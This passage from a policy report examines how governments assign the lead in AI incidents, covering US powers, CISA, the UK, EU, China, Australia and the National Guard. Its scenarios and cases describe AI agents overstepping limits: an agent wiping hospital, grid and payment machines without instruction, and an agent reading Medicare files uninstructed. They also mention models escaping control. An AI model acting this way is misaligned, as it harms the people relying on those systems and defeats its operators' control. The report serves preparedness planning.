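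The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), the force will also examine how organisations report AI incidents and how the government could respond better under its existing authorities. The force could therefore settle who deals with a company like the one in Ohio. Until it does, Clayton has two roles in an AI incident, as leader of the new force and as head of the office that leads only the intelligence work under PPD-41. None of the named leaders comes from CISA, the FBI or FEMA, which would do most of the practical work.

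The White House has also changed its national cyber director, who advises the President on cyber policy. On 19 November news broke that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would replace Sean Cairncross. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*, she would serve in an acting capacity. Under the draft plan, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the director before declaring a significant incident.

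### What the government can compel

CISA's directives are the fastest of the government's powers. They can require federal civilian agencies to install a patch, change passwords or disconnect a product. In the SolarWinds case, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect the affected software within about a day. The directives do not apply to states, private companies or military and intelligence networks. In the Ohio case, CISA could order a federal civilian agency to stop using the agent, but not the bank or the hospital.

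The Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a significant incident under a 2021 law. The declaration lasts up to 120 days and is renewable. It opens the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which can pay for technical help when other resources are likely to be insufficient. The fund could help a small hospital that cannot afford specialists, but the declaration does not let CISA give orders to anyone.

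Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the President can declare a national emergency to gain access to emergency powers in more than 100 other laws. He must name the powers he intends to use, and the Act adds none of its own. The declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it, and Congress can end it earlier by a resolution, which he can veto. Few of the powers suit a runaway AI agent. The Communications Act of 1934, for instance, allows the President to close or take over wire communications, but only after he proclaims a war or a threat of war. Lawyers also disagree about how far it covers the internet.

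The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the President freeze property and forbid transactions in response to an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The Treasury uses it against foreign hackers and the companies that serve them. The administration's list of cyber measures, in Tulsa Today's *National Cyber Director Selected* (2026), includes sanctions on Aeza Group, Media Land and Zservers, which it describes as ransomware enablers. If a foreign company ran the agent and refused to stop it, the Treasury could use the Act to cut the company off from American banks and suppliers. The Act would not help against an American company with no foreign connection.

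Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can require companies to accept its contracts and fulfil them before other orders. In March 2020 President Trump used it to make General Motors produce ventilators. In a large AI incident, the government might use it to get hospitals replacement servers or repair specialists before other customers. The Act also lets the government gather information from companies. President Biden used that power in a 2023 order that made developers report safety tests of their most powerful models, but Trump later revoked the order. Using the power to obtain the logs of an AI agent that is causing damage would be new, and a company could challenge it in court.

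Most of the Act's powers are temporary. Congress's 2018 renewal kept them in force until 30 September 2025, and their use after that date depends on further extensions. Their status at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed, so planners should not rely on them until lawyers have checked. Even in full force, the Act is a way to get companies to supply things, and it contains no obvious power to make a company switch off its product.

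Export controls can restrict an AI model more directly. Horizon reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to limit foreign access to one frontier model, although neither the executive order nor the memorandum mentioned export controls. The government can thus use an old law in an unexpected way. But limiting foreign access would not stop the model from running inside the United States.

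The government has more options when the attacker is abroad. In August 2026 Trump announced that federal law enforcement agencies could work with private companies on offensive cyber operations against foreign attackers (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). When a domestic company has only lost control of its agent, indirect routes are more promising. Federal regulators can tell a bank to disconnect a supplier. The bank or the hospital can also ask a court for an emergency order against the company, though on a Saturday night it may be faster for them to disconnect their own networks.

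### CISA's staff and its October 2026 strategy

CISA has little power to compel, so it depends on having staff whom victims want to call. The Trump administration cut some 1,000 employees, according to Associated Press' *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms* (2026), and Horizon puts the loss at about a third of the workforce. CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director during Trump's second term, and Nick Andersen has been acting director since February 2026. In November, senators questioned the nominee for the permanent post, Michael LoSapio of the technology company Palantir, about proposed budget and staff cuts.

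The effects are already visible in election security. State and local election officials told the Associated Press that CISA no longer offered exercises and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) they had used in earlier years, while the agency said it had consistently provided services. The specialists who test a network in quiet periods often have the skills victims need in an emergency, and get to know the people who run it. However, the officials' accounts do not show how quickly CISA would respond to a damaged hospital.

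On 26 October 2026, CISA published *CISA 2030*, a strategy to find and remove intruders from critical infrastructure sooner, improve the use of intelligence and strengthen emergency communications. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* mentions support for 5G and 6G networks and commercial satellites, which would help responders if an attack took down ordinary telephones. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026), CISA also wants to build capacity in its ten regional offices so that it can mobilise help faster. If CISA can hire the specialists, this would bring them closer to local hospitals and power companies.

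A change in CISA's strategy could weaken the response to incidents like the Ohio case. CISA will give lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and concentrate on the infrastructure whose loss would do the most damage, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026), which draws on several trade publications. An all-hazards approach prepares for a failure whatever its cause, so it covers an agent that acts without instruction, a faulty update and a hacker. Under a strategy built around removing adversaries, the first two may get less attention. The focus on consequences partly compensates, since a major hospital network matters whatever disabled it, but a small hospital may get less attention both because no adversary was involved and because its loss would do less damage.

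The strategy contains little about AI, according to Utility Dive coverage cited by The Vanguard USA. It also does not identify which services will shrink. CISA must begin reviewing its services by 25 December 2026 and present an implementation plan by 24 April 2027. Until then, hospitals and banks cannot be sure which kinds of federal help will remain available.

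## How do other governments assign the lead, and which arrangement suits AI incidents?

Britain and Australia name one lead for each kind of emergency and have a fallback for emergencies that fit no category. The United States instead splits the lead for cyber incidents. The European Union (EU) leaves the lead to its member states. Of the four governments other than the United States, only China is known to mention AI security in its national emergency plan.

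| | Usual lead | What brings in the centre | Is AI named? | When armed forces enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Department responsible for the affected sector | Effects across several sectors, or a crisis beyond one department | Not in the published list of leads | At a civilian department's request, normally with a minister's approval |
| European Union | Each member state's authorities | An incident too big for one state, or with significant effects in two or more | In the AI Act, which is separate from the cyber crisis plan | By national decision, or when a state asks the others for help |
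| China | Local government, then higher levels as severity rises | An emergency beyond a province's capacity | Yes | On orders from the State Council and the Central Military Commission |
| Australia | Agency listed for that hazard | An extreme or catastrophic crisis | Not in the hazard list of November 2025 | At a civil authority's request |

### The United Kingdom

Local services handle most British emergencies. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's crisis manual, describes two higher tiers. When local services need national help, one ministry becomes the lead government department and coordinates the others. When the effects spread across sectors or exceed what that ministry can manage, the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, coordinates the response through COBR, the central crisis committee.

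The affected sector usually determines which ministry leads. In the UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023), the Treasury leads for financial services, the energy department for electricity in Great Britain and the health department for hospitals in England. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland lead for their own health services. These leads stay the same whether a cyberattack, a software failure or a supply problem caused the disruption. An AI incident at an English hospital therefore has a lead, although the list has no entry for AI. (The government left out a few types of risk on national security grounds.)

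When no ministry is the obvious lead, the Cabinet Office advises on the choice and coordinates the response, "leading where necessary", until a lead is confirmed. It also leads in a "whole-of-system" crisis, which has catastrophic effects across much of the country. In 2024 the UK's Covid-19 inquiry recommended abolishing the lead-department model for preparing for such crises. The government kept the model, but the Cabinet Office now shares the planning for them. In its *Module 1 Implementation Update*, a progress report to Parliament, the government promised a fuller statement of lead departments' duties by the end of 2025.

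The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* records that in July 2026 the Prime Minister moved responsibility for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute into the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office, which fills in when there is no lead department, now employs the state's AI testers, although they are evaluators and not an emergency team. The same reorganisation broke up the science and technology department, which the 2023 list names as the lead for telecommunications, and gave that work to the culture department. Unless officials update such lists whenever departments change, people responding to a crisis will contact a department that no longer exists.

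### Australia and the Medicare case

The Australian Government assigns a coordinating agency to each hazard in its Crisis Management Framework. In the November 2025 version of the hazard list, the Department of Home Affairs is the coordinating agency for cyber incidents, the energy department for power failures and the health department for public health. The list has no entry for AI or finance. The last revision the Australian Government (2025) records, from September 2025, made only minor administrative changes.

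Australia's fallback is more specific than Britain's. The National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) coordinates the response to a new or unlisted crisis, or to several crises at once, until officials agree on another agency. In an extreme or catastrophic crisis, the Prime Minister normally leads and NEMA coordinates. Australia's cyber plan gained a matching top tier in June 2025, according to The Strategist's *Preparing for cyberattacks is good; preventing them is better* (2025).

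Australia would probably not have treated the OpenAI agent's entry into the Medicare portal as a new kind of incident. It defines a cyber incident as an unwanted or unexpected event that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. The definition does not require an attacker, so it covers an agent that reads internal files without being instructed to. Home Affairs would have coordinated the response if the case had grown into a crisis.

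In February 2026, four months before the intrusion, The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* warned against relying on this route. The article, on an Australian security think tank's website, noted that the National AI Plan of December 2025 had left AI incidents to the existing framework, and argued that Australia could end up using cyber arrangements that don't suit an AI crisis. It called for a separate plan that would bring AI companies, outside experts and data-centre operators into the government's coordination meetings.

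The Medicare case only partly supports this argument. A meeting that included OpenAI would have been useful, but nobody could have called one before the company sent its email on 10 September. An AI agency would have known no more than Home Affairs did. Australia already had a round-the-clock cyber hotline that OpenAI could have called. A duty to report to a named contact by a set deadline would have made more difference than a new lead agency.

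Few countries have dealt with this problem. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near-misses. The review also found clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises. The Beijing-based organisation used only public information and left out military uses of AI, so it may have missed secret government arrangements.

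### The European Union

In June 2025 EU ministers adopted a blueprint for managing cyber crises. It is a recommendation, and it leaves each member state in charge of incidents on its own territory. Cooperation takes place at three levels:

- National incident-response teams exchange technical information, such as the signs of a particular intrusion.
- National crisis managers meet in a network called EU-CyCLONe, where they build a shared picture and prepare choices for ministers.
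- Ministers coordinate politically through the Council of the EU, whose rotating presidency can activate its crisis procedure.

The EU counts an incident as large-scale if it exceeds one member state's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two. The EU can then help with money and with specialists from its Cybersecurity Reserve, but it has no army and no single commander. Under the solidarity clause of the EU treaties, a state hit by a terrorist attack or a disaster can ask the others for help, including military help.

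AI is governed by a different law and partly by different people. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and agents, while national authorities supervise most products built on them. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from a model's developer and ask it to restrict or withdraw the model. The US government has no equivalent standing power. But the Commission's procedure was written for supervision, which involves gathering evidence and hearing from companies, so it would be slow in an attack that lasts an hour.

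Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the code's reporting deadlines with Chinese rules. The code gives developers two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Both deadlines are much shorter than the 84 days in the Medicare case, but too long to help during a fast attack.

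If one agent disrupted hospitals in France and banks in Germany, each country would lead at home and EU-CyCLONe would compare their reports. The AI Office could make demands of the model's developer, but a product supplier that had only built the agent on someone else's model might answer to a national authority instead. The EU has more power over AI companies than the United States, but the officials who hold that power are separate from those who manage the response to a cyber crisis.

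### China

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security with earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security among the dangers that need broad monitoring and prevention. Two months later President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

The September 2025 guide has more practical detail. A national standards committee wrote it for companies that provide generative AI services. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and backdoors. Under the guide, companies should automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs. The guide divides their work into the four phases of China's emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery.

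In China, local government normally leads the response to an emergency. As the emergency grows, the lead moves up to the province and then to the central government, called the State Council. The Communist Party directs the system at every level. The Cyberspace Administration coordinates the ministries in cyber incidents. It also registers public-facing AI models, so it is the most likely coordinator for an AI incident that begins in a network. Soldiers, armed police and militia take part under emergency law and on orders from the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

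China has included AI on a list of dangers and has a guide for companies, but these do not amount to a tested division of work between ministries. The Strategist was therefore generous in concluding that China was the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Zhang and colleagues consider China's emergency preparedness for AI underdeveloped, and find that its current rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. China's advantage is its chain of authority over its companies, which could let officials stop a Chinese company's agent quickly, although they might not learn of the problem in time.

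### One incident and four possible leads

Suppose a British software company runs an AI agent that installs updates for a group of English hospitals, an electricity distributor and a payment processor. At 09:00 an update fails, and the agent starts wiping and rebuilding machines without instruction. Doctors lose access to blood-test results. At 09:40 the distributor can no longer control its substations remotely, and at 10:30 card payments stop in thousands of shops. The company has 12 engineers who can repair the machines by hand, and all three customers want them first.

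The lead has to get the agent stopped and decide where the engineers go.

**The department for the damaged sector.** The health department would know which hospitals can postpone operations. It already deals with their managers and has legal powers over the health service in England. For an incident confined to hospitals, this arrangement is hard to improve on. By 10:30, however, health, energy and the Treasury would each be leading a response. Each would have good reasons to claim the engineers, and each might mistake its own problem for a local fault because it could not see the other two. Defenders of the British model can rightly answer that COBR exists for this situation, but once COBR meets, the Cabinet Office is coordinating and the sector departments are supporting it.

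The National Cyber Security Centre would be the lead most likely to notice that the three victims share a supplier, because it hears from every sector and its specialists can read the logs. But it has no special knowledge of whether a hospital laboratory should get help before a substation, and no minister has given it the authority to decide. It would also be a strange choice for an AI-assisted biological attack. Supporters of this option could point to Australia, where the cyber coordinator organises the response while other agencies keep their own powers and manage the effects in their own sectors. This works as long as the agencies agree, but three departments competing for 12 engineers may not.

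**A dedicated AI unit.** In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed a US office modelled on the White House office for pandemic preparedness. It would forecast dangerous capabilities, stay in regular contact with AI developers, write response plans, coordinate with other agencies and alert the President in an emergency. They also proposed a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI threats. They argued that without such people, junior officials may not know whom to tell about a warning and senior officials may not understand why it matters.

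These duties are mostly preparation and warning, so putting the unit in charge of the response would go further than the proposal. This would clearly help in the British example, since the unit might already know the software company's engineers and how to suspend the agent. But somebody has to suspect AI before calling an AI unit, and at 09:00 the hospitals see only a computer fault. The unit would also have little experience of hospitals or power grids. It would be most useful in Wasil and colleagues' three main scenarios, which all begin at an AI developer, with a model that escapes control, the theft of a model, or the release of one that helps people make biological weapons. Its supporters could reply that it can join every serious computer incident from the start, before anyone has confirmed AI involvement. That would be sensible, but the unit doesn't need to lead the response to do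 it.

**The centre of government.** The Cabinet Office can bring the three departments together and get a decision from ministers that all of them have to accept. It can send eight engineers to the substations, for example, because the hospitals can run on generators for only a day. But central control can delay the response, because departments may stop deciding things for themselves once COBR is involved, and ministers may spend an hour on briefings while the agent wipes more machines. The centre also has few people who could run a hospital or a network. Its supporters can answer these objections by proposing that it only settle disputes between sectors. The company should suspend the agent without waiting for COBR, and the hospitals should keep treating patients under their own managers.

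No government has publicly tested these four designs against the same AI incident. The nearest real case, which did not involve AI, came in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and doctors' surgeries on the same day. British officials met in COBR, and Australia convened the National Coordination Mechanism, a crisis forum that NEMA runs. Both governments used a central forum even though the cause was technical. The case does not show how the centre would choose between competing claims, because CrowdStrike had already withdrawn the update and published a repair.

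*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), a small pilot study, rated the capabilities governments would need in a range of AI crises. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every method. When the researchers counted only measures that would change the outcome of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32 percent. These figures are weak evidence, because the study rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They are still consistent with the British example, where good coordination helps, as it does in almost any crisis, but suspending the agent is the most valuable act that Tuesday.

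The centre is therefore the best lead for an incident that crosses sectors, provided that the company or its customers can stop the agent without asking the centre first. The cyber agency should direct the technical work, with AI specialists working alongside it. If an incident is confined to one sector, that sector's department should lead.

### Naming a lead for each class of crisis

Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments choose in advance a lead institution, and if possible a particular office within it, for each class of AI crisis. Their four classes are loss of control, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the use of AI to concentrate power. Choosing early would take little effort. It would save officials from arguing over who leads in the first hour of a crisis and give each lead a reason to train.

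It works well when the harm itself points to the right lead, as an outbreak of disease points to the health authorities. In the British example, the harm and the class point in different directions, and the class changes during the day:

| Time | What officials know | Lead chosen by class of crisis | Lead chosen by visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Hospitals cannot see test results | None, since nobody suspects AI | Health department |
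| 09:50 | Substations are affected too, perhaps by hackers | Body named for cyberattacks | Cabinet Office |
| 12:00 | An uninstructed AI agent caused both | Body named for loss of control | Cabinet Office |
| 18:00 | Power and payments are back, but hospitals have a backlog | Body named for loss of control | Health department |

If the class of incident determines who leads, the lead changes at noon because investigators have learnt something about the cause, even though the hospitals and substations still need the same help. At 18:00, specialists in runaway AI are still directing what has become a hospital emergency. The pilot study also gives reason for caution, because the capabilities needed varied about as much within a class as between classes. Two cyberattacks could differ as much as a cyberattack and an outbreak. Naming leads in advance is still worthwhile, but the first choice should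 depend on who is being harmed.

### An interim lead and a handover

The British and Australian fallbacks both provide an interim lead. Britain uses the Cabinet Office, which is closer to ministers, and Australia uses NEMA, which has more practice in running emergencies. A country could combine them by letting the centre settle priorities while its emergency agency runs the operation, much as Australia does in a catastrophe. In both countries the interim role lasts until somebody agrees on a successor, which could take an hour or a week. A tighter rule would work like this:

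1. The affected organisations and the company running the AI system limit the damage at once, without waiting for a lead.
2. If the harm is in one sector, that sector's department leads.
3. If harm appears in a second sector, or nobody can agree on the sector within 30 minutes, the duty officer at the centre of government becomes interim lead automatically.
4. The cyber agency and the government's AI specialists join as supporting agencies as soon as anyone suspects that they may be needed.
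5. The interim lead reviews the choice after six hours and every 12 hours after that.

The 30 minutes and six hours are starting points, and exercises may show they are wrong. Step 3 will produce false alarms, since two unrelated faults can easily happen on the same morning. Checking a false alarm takes a duty officer and a few specialists some hours, but waiting for proof of a common cause could do much more harm.

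The interim lead should hand over when most of the remaining harm is in one sector, or when another body is clearly better able to direct the rest of the response. It stays in charge until the new lead has accepted and has staff on duty. The handover briefing should cover what has been shut down and on whose authority, when each approval expires, which requests are still open and what is still unknown. Everyone involved, including companies and any military units, needs to know the exact time of the change, or two bodies may give them different tasks.

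In Australia, an agency that gives up the lead becomes a supporting agency and continues to manage the consequences in its own sector, so officials who know the hospitals, for example, stay involved when another department takes over. The central department can also start a change of lead itself after consulting senior officials, which helps when an overstretched agency is reluctant to hand over the lead.

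In the British example, the Cabinet Office takes over at about 09:50. It reviews its role at about 15:50 and keeps the lead because payments are still failing. By 18:00 power and payments are back and the hospitals have thousands of blood tests to repeat, so it hands the lead to the health department early. The AI Security Institute continues to study why the agent wiped the machines. If investigators found on Wednesday that a foreign state had hijacked the agent, the police, the intelligence agencies and perhaps the Ministry of Defence would have new work, but the health department would still lead the hospitals' recovery.

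## What can armed forces add, and what are the limits?

The civilian body leading the response may need people and equipment that only the armed forces can send in time. No military unit could have reached the hospital group soon enough to save its 60 servers from the one-hour attack. Troops could do more over the following days, especially if the attacker had also cut the region's electricity and telephones.

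### What the armed forces can supply

In that wider attack, the hospitals' needs and the military's help would match up as follows:

| Military help | Need it meets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defenders | Find the attacker's entry point, check backups, rebuild servers | They don't know the hospitals' systems |
| Secure communications | Satellite and radio links while telephones are down | Hospitals and ambulances need compatible equipment |
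| Transport | Move patients, staff and replacement servers | An overseas deployment may need the same aircraft and drivers |
| Generators and engineers | Keep wards and water pumps running | Generators need regular fuel deliveries |
| Medical care | Extra beds, doctors and nurses | Many part-time military medics already work in civilian hospitals |
| Intelligence | Warn of the next targets, help to identify a foreign attacker | Much of it is too secret to share with a hospital |
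| Operations against attackers abroad | Disable the computers behind the attack | They need confident attribution and restore nothing |

Most of these needs would be the same after a storm, and American troops have long experience meeting them. Cyber support is newer. GAO's *Civil Support* (2016) found that the Pentagon's standing order for domestic support listed groups of forces for search and rescue, transport and medical care, but none for cyber incidents. The Pentagon added cyber support to the order in 2019.

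The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) lists three missions for US Cyber Command, the headquarters for military operations on computer networks: defending the Pentagon's own systems, supporting other commanders and defending the United States from cyberattacks. But Admiral Michael Rogers, who led Cyber Command in 2016, said the Pentagon had neither the resources nor the task of defending every computer in the country, according to Nextgov's *How should the Pentagon confront civil cyber emergencies?* (2016). He added that the Department of Homeland Security was responsible for the government's cyber help to private companies.

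Operations abroad are the only item in the table that a hospital, a state or CISA could not arrange itself. Cyber Command might be able to disable an attacking agent that ran on a server in a hostile country. If the server was in Germany, calling the hosting company would probably be quicker than a military operation and would not damage relations with an ally. In a control incident, the company running the agent can usually stop it without a military operation.

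### The National Guard's three duty statuses

American cities and counties usually get military cyber help from their state's National Guard. Dugas (2022), in *Cyberspace Multiplier*, explains how its members' three legal statuses apply to cyber work:

| Status | Who can order it | Who commands | Who pays | Typical cyber work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | The governor | The governor | The state | Help a county recover from ransomware |
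| Title 32 | The governor, with the President's or defence secretary's approval | The governor | The federal government | Training, and some homeland security tasks |
| Title 10 | The President or the Pentagon, under a federal law | The President and the defence secretary | The federal government | Missions for Cyber Command or another federal headquarters |

State active duty is normally the quickest option because the governor needs nobody's approval, but its drawback is the cost to the state. In 2018, ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) took more than 2,000 computers offline at Colorado's transport department. The governor declared an emergency, which allowed him to call out the Guard and spend $2 million on the response.

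Title 32 would move the cost to the federal government, but the law is unclear about when a cyber response qualifies. A governor can request money for protecting infrastructure that the defence secretary considers critical to national security. A regional power grid might qualify, but a county courthouse probably would not. In the defence act for 2021, Congress told the Pentagon to clarify when it would pay for the Guard's response to a cyberattack. A governor who is unsure but needs to act urgently can start the team on state active duty and settle the funding later.

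Changing status in the middle of an incident takes longer. Suppose a Guard team has spent three days helping a county when Cyber Command finds the same foreign hackers inside several defence companies and wants the team's two best analysts for a federal mission. The analysts need Title 10 orders, which end the governor's command over them, and may also need access to federal equipment and training.

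NGAUS, the Guard's main lobbying association, calls this a serious barrier in *Cyber Readiness*, a May 2026 briefing for Congress. It wants a law that would speed up the move from Title 32 to Title 10 while preserving governors' authority. The briefing doesn't include figures on how long the change takes, so the size of the delay is unclear. A faster change would also mean the county loses its analysts sooner, a drawback the association does not discuss.

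A dual-status commander, who is in charge of both state and federal troops, could reduce confusion but has to give each order under either state or federal authority. As of early 2022, Dugas knew of no public case in which such a commander had directed the response to a cyber incident.

### Minnesota and Nebraska call out the Guard

In July 2025, a cyberattack on St. Paul, Minnesota's capital, was more than the city could handle. National Guard specialists worked with city staff for 17 days, strengthening protection on the city's computers and helping with recovery, according to the National Guard Association of the United States (NGAUS). The city did not pay the ransom the attackers demanded, and the attackers claimed to have put 43 gigabytes of stolen data online.

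Minnesota called on the Guard again in April 2026. A cyberattack on Winona County began on Monday 6 April, and the governor signed an order sending the Guard the next day, after the county asked for help, according to the National Law Review's *Winona County Victim of Cyber Attack* (2026). Civilian responders were already helping. FOX 9's *Walz authorizes National Guard to support after cyberattack* lists the state's technology agency and criminal investigators, the League of Minnesota Cities, the FBI and outside cybersecurity experts.

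The Minnesota National Guard sent 15 specialists to help Winona County after a cyberattack. The county's emergency manager told reporters that the specialists made the recovery faster and more thorough and were looking for weaknesses in the network, according to CBS News' *Minnesota National Guard deployed to help Winona County after cyberattack*. The county had suffered another attack in January, apparently by a different criminal.

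A breach on 9 October 2026 disrupted telephones and internet service in North Platte, Nebraska, and surrounding Lincoln County, though the 911 service kept working. The city and county disconnected software they shared, and the county closed its offices and courthouse early. By the next day the governor had authorised the Guard's Cyber Protection Team to help, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyber incident closes offices, disrupts North Platte and Lincoln County phones* (2026). The state's emergency management agency coordinated the help.

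These cases suggest that a governor can authorise a Guard team within about a day and that local officials value the help. They are weaker evidence that the Guard shortens recovery, since nobody can compare Winona County with an identical county that had no help. None of the accounts attributes the attacks to AI. Each attack hit a single local government or, in Nebraska, two that shared software. If a single software flaw disabled ten counties and each needed as many specialists as Winona did, the state would have to find 150 specialists.

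### Three commands that each expected to lead

If the President sends federal cyber troops as well, one military headquarters has to direct them, even though civilians lead the overall response. In 2016 three headquarters expected that job, as GAO found when it asked them:

- Northern Command expected to lead in the continental United States, Alaska and the Caribbean territories.
- Pacific Command expected to lead in Hawaii and the Pacific territories.
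- Cyber Command expected to lead the support for domestic cyber incidents, while the two regional commands thought it would be assisting them.

The Pentagon's documents contained the same disagreement. Northern Command's approved plan gave that command the lead for domestic support, which might include help with cyber incidents. But in a 2010 agreement, the defence and homeland security secretaries had named Cyber Command to receive requests for cyber help. Homeland Security could therefore have called one headquarters while another was preparing to take charge. The guidance also did not cover the dual-status commander's role in a cyber incident. In one exercise, Guard and federal troops outside that commander's control failed to coordinate.

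In a separate audit the same year, GAO found that the Pentagon had no database of the Guard's cyber units and what they could do. Some of the Pentagon's exercises took place in classified settings, which kept out participants who would matter in a real incident, and few included the companies that own critical infrastructure. Congress had asked for a full plan for Cyber Command's support to civil authorities, but the Pentagon sent a collection of documents instead. In November 2017 GAO judged that these documents fully covered two of the six required elements, partly covered three and omitted the one on training.

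The Pentagon has since fixed much of this, at least on paper. It issued an interim policy on cyber support in June 2017, revised its standing order in 2019 and drafted an instruction on dual-status commanders. GAO then closed its recommendation on roles, judging it implemented. Before the 2020 elections, the National Guard Bureau briefed officials on the kinds of cyber units each state had. All three commands have also taken part in tabletop exercises on legal authority and command.

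The 2017 policy may no longer be in force. It is missing from a May 2026 version of *DoW Issuances*, the Pentagon's list of temporary policy memoranda. (DoW stands for Department of War, the Department of Defense's secondary name since September 2025.) A permanent instruction may have replaced the policy, but state planners should check whether it still applies before relying on it.

### The infrastructure task force and the West Virginia pilot

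In June 2026 a Pentagon official still described the lines of command for a cyberattack as unsettled. Colonel Adolph Rodriguez works at the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command, a part of Cyber Command that took its present form in May 2025. He told a conference in Baltimore that he was drafting the framework for a joint task force to defend critical infrastructure. The most important matter, he said, was who would be in control and how the powers of CISA, the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military would fit together. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Cyber Defense Command drafting plan to defend critical infrastructure* reports three main ideas:

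- The task force would combine Northern Command's authority for domestic support with Cyber Command's authority for network operations, under a lasting campaign plan.
- It would organise its work by sector, in a structure similar to FEMA's, so that the same people could train together before an attack.
- It would define "digital green zones", named after the protected areas in Iraq and Afghanistan, to establish which systems need securing and which data leaders can trust.

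Combining the two commands' authority would address the disagreement that GAO found. With a standing structure, officials would also not have to create one during an attack. But Rodriguez, a colonel speaking at a conference, was describing a draft, and his remarks do not show that the commands or the civilian agencies had accepted it. According to DVIDS (2026), his command's main job is to protect the Pentagon's network, so it would have to learn how power companies and hospitals work or rely on people who already know.

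Some of those people could come from the Guard. In September 2025 the West Virginia National Guard led the first multi-state pilot of a task force for defence critical infrastructure, meaning the power, water and other services that military operations depend on. Fifty-four people volunteered, and the Guard chose 24 members from 10 states. They first joined a Department of Energy exercise at Plum Island, New York, where they worked with power companies on a live electricity grid set up for training. Evaluators then tested their readiness at Marshall University in West Virginia from 21 to 24 September.

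The pilot brought together CISA, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Energy and private partners, according to *West Virginia National Guard Leads First-Ever Multi-State Cyber Defense Critical Infrastructure Pilot* (Bodker, 2025). This makes it a better rehearsal for a real incident than the closed exercises GAO criticised. However, the article comes from the West Virginia Guard itself and includes no test results. The task force is also meant to assist military commands first and later to expand to more states, so a water company that supplies a naval base might benefit well before a rural hospital.

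### When a war needs the same people

The most serious objection to relying on the armed forces is that an enemy could attack at home in order to keep them there. Kane, Webber and colleagues, in *Defending the Homeland Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks*, a RAND report, imagine a campaign of this kind during an invasion of an American ally:

1. Attacks on electrical substations leave 500,000 people around Washington without power for about two days, and ransomware slows the emergency services.
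2. Malware disrupts the railways, ports and shipping companies that would carry American troops and equipment abroad.
3. In December a larger attack cuts power to half the Washington region for 72 hours. Some hospitals' backup systems, which last up to 48 hours, run out, and hundreds of people die of cold.

The President then calls the Guard of Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia into federal service. Governors of the worst-affected states try to keep their troops by mobilising them for state duty first. Separating the units and putting them under federal command takes more time.

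The same specialists can appear in several plans. Much of the Army's and Air Force's medical capability is in the National Guard, and Kane and colleagues note that some military cyber specialists hold cybersecurity jobs in private companies. A nurse or analyst could be listed in the emergency plans of a hospital, a governor and the Pentagon but be able to serve under only one. The scenario is hypothetical, and the researchers do not estimate how likely it is. But double counting is a problem in any large emergency, even without a war.

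A government can count each person only once when it estimates surge capacity. It could ask Guard members about their civilian jobs and leave out those whom a hospital or power company could not spare. It could also reserve some teams by law for domestic work, but reserving them would leave the Pentagon with fewer people for a war. That only moves the shortage unless somebody pays for extra teams.

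### Unfamiliar systems, dependence and trust

Soldiers may also arrive without knowing the systems they have come to repair. An analyst who disconnects the wrong controller at a power station can cause a blackout. Cyber Shield, an annual exercise, brought together more than 1,000 people from 44 states and territories in July 2026 to practise defending a simulated power network. Ramírez-Rodríguez writes in the National Guard Bureau's own account, *Cyber Shield 2026 validates Guard cyber readiness for critical infrastructure defense*, that knowing a facility and having its owner's trust matter as much as technical skill.

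This objection applies less to the many Guard members who work in cybersecurity or engineering in civilian life than to full-time soldiers. These Guard members may still not know the hospital's particular software, so the hospital's own engineers should decide which machines the team may touch. AI models are harder still, because a Guard team can block an agent's access to a network but cannot explain the agent's behaviour without logs from the company that runs it. For that work, the lead agency needs the company's engineers and government model testers rather than more soldiers.

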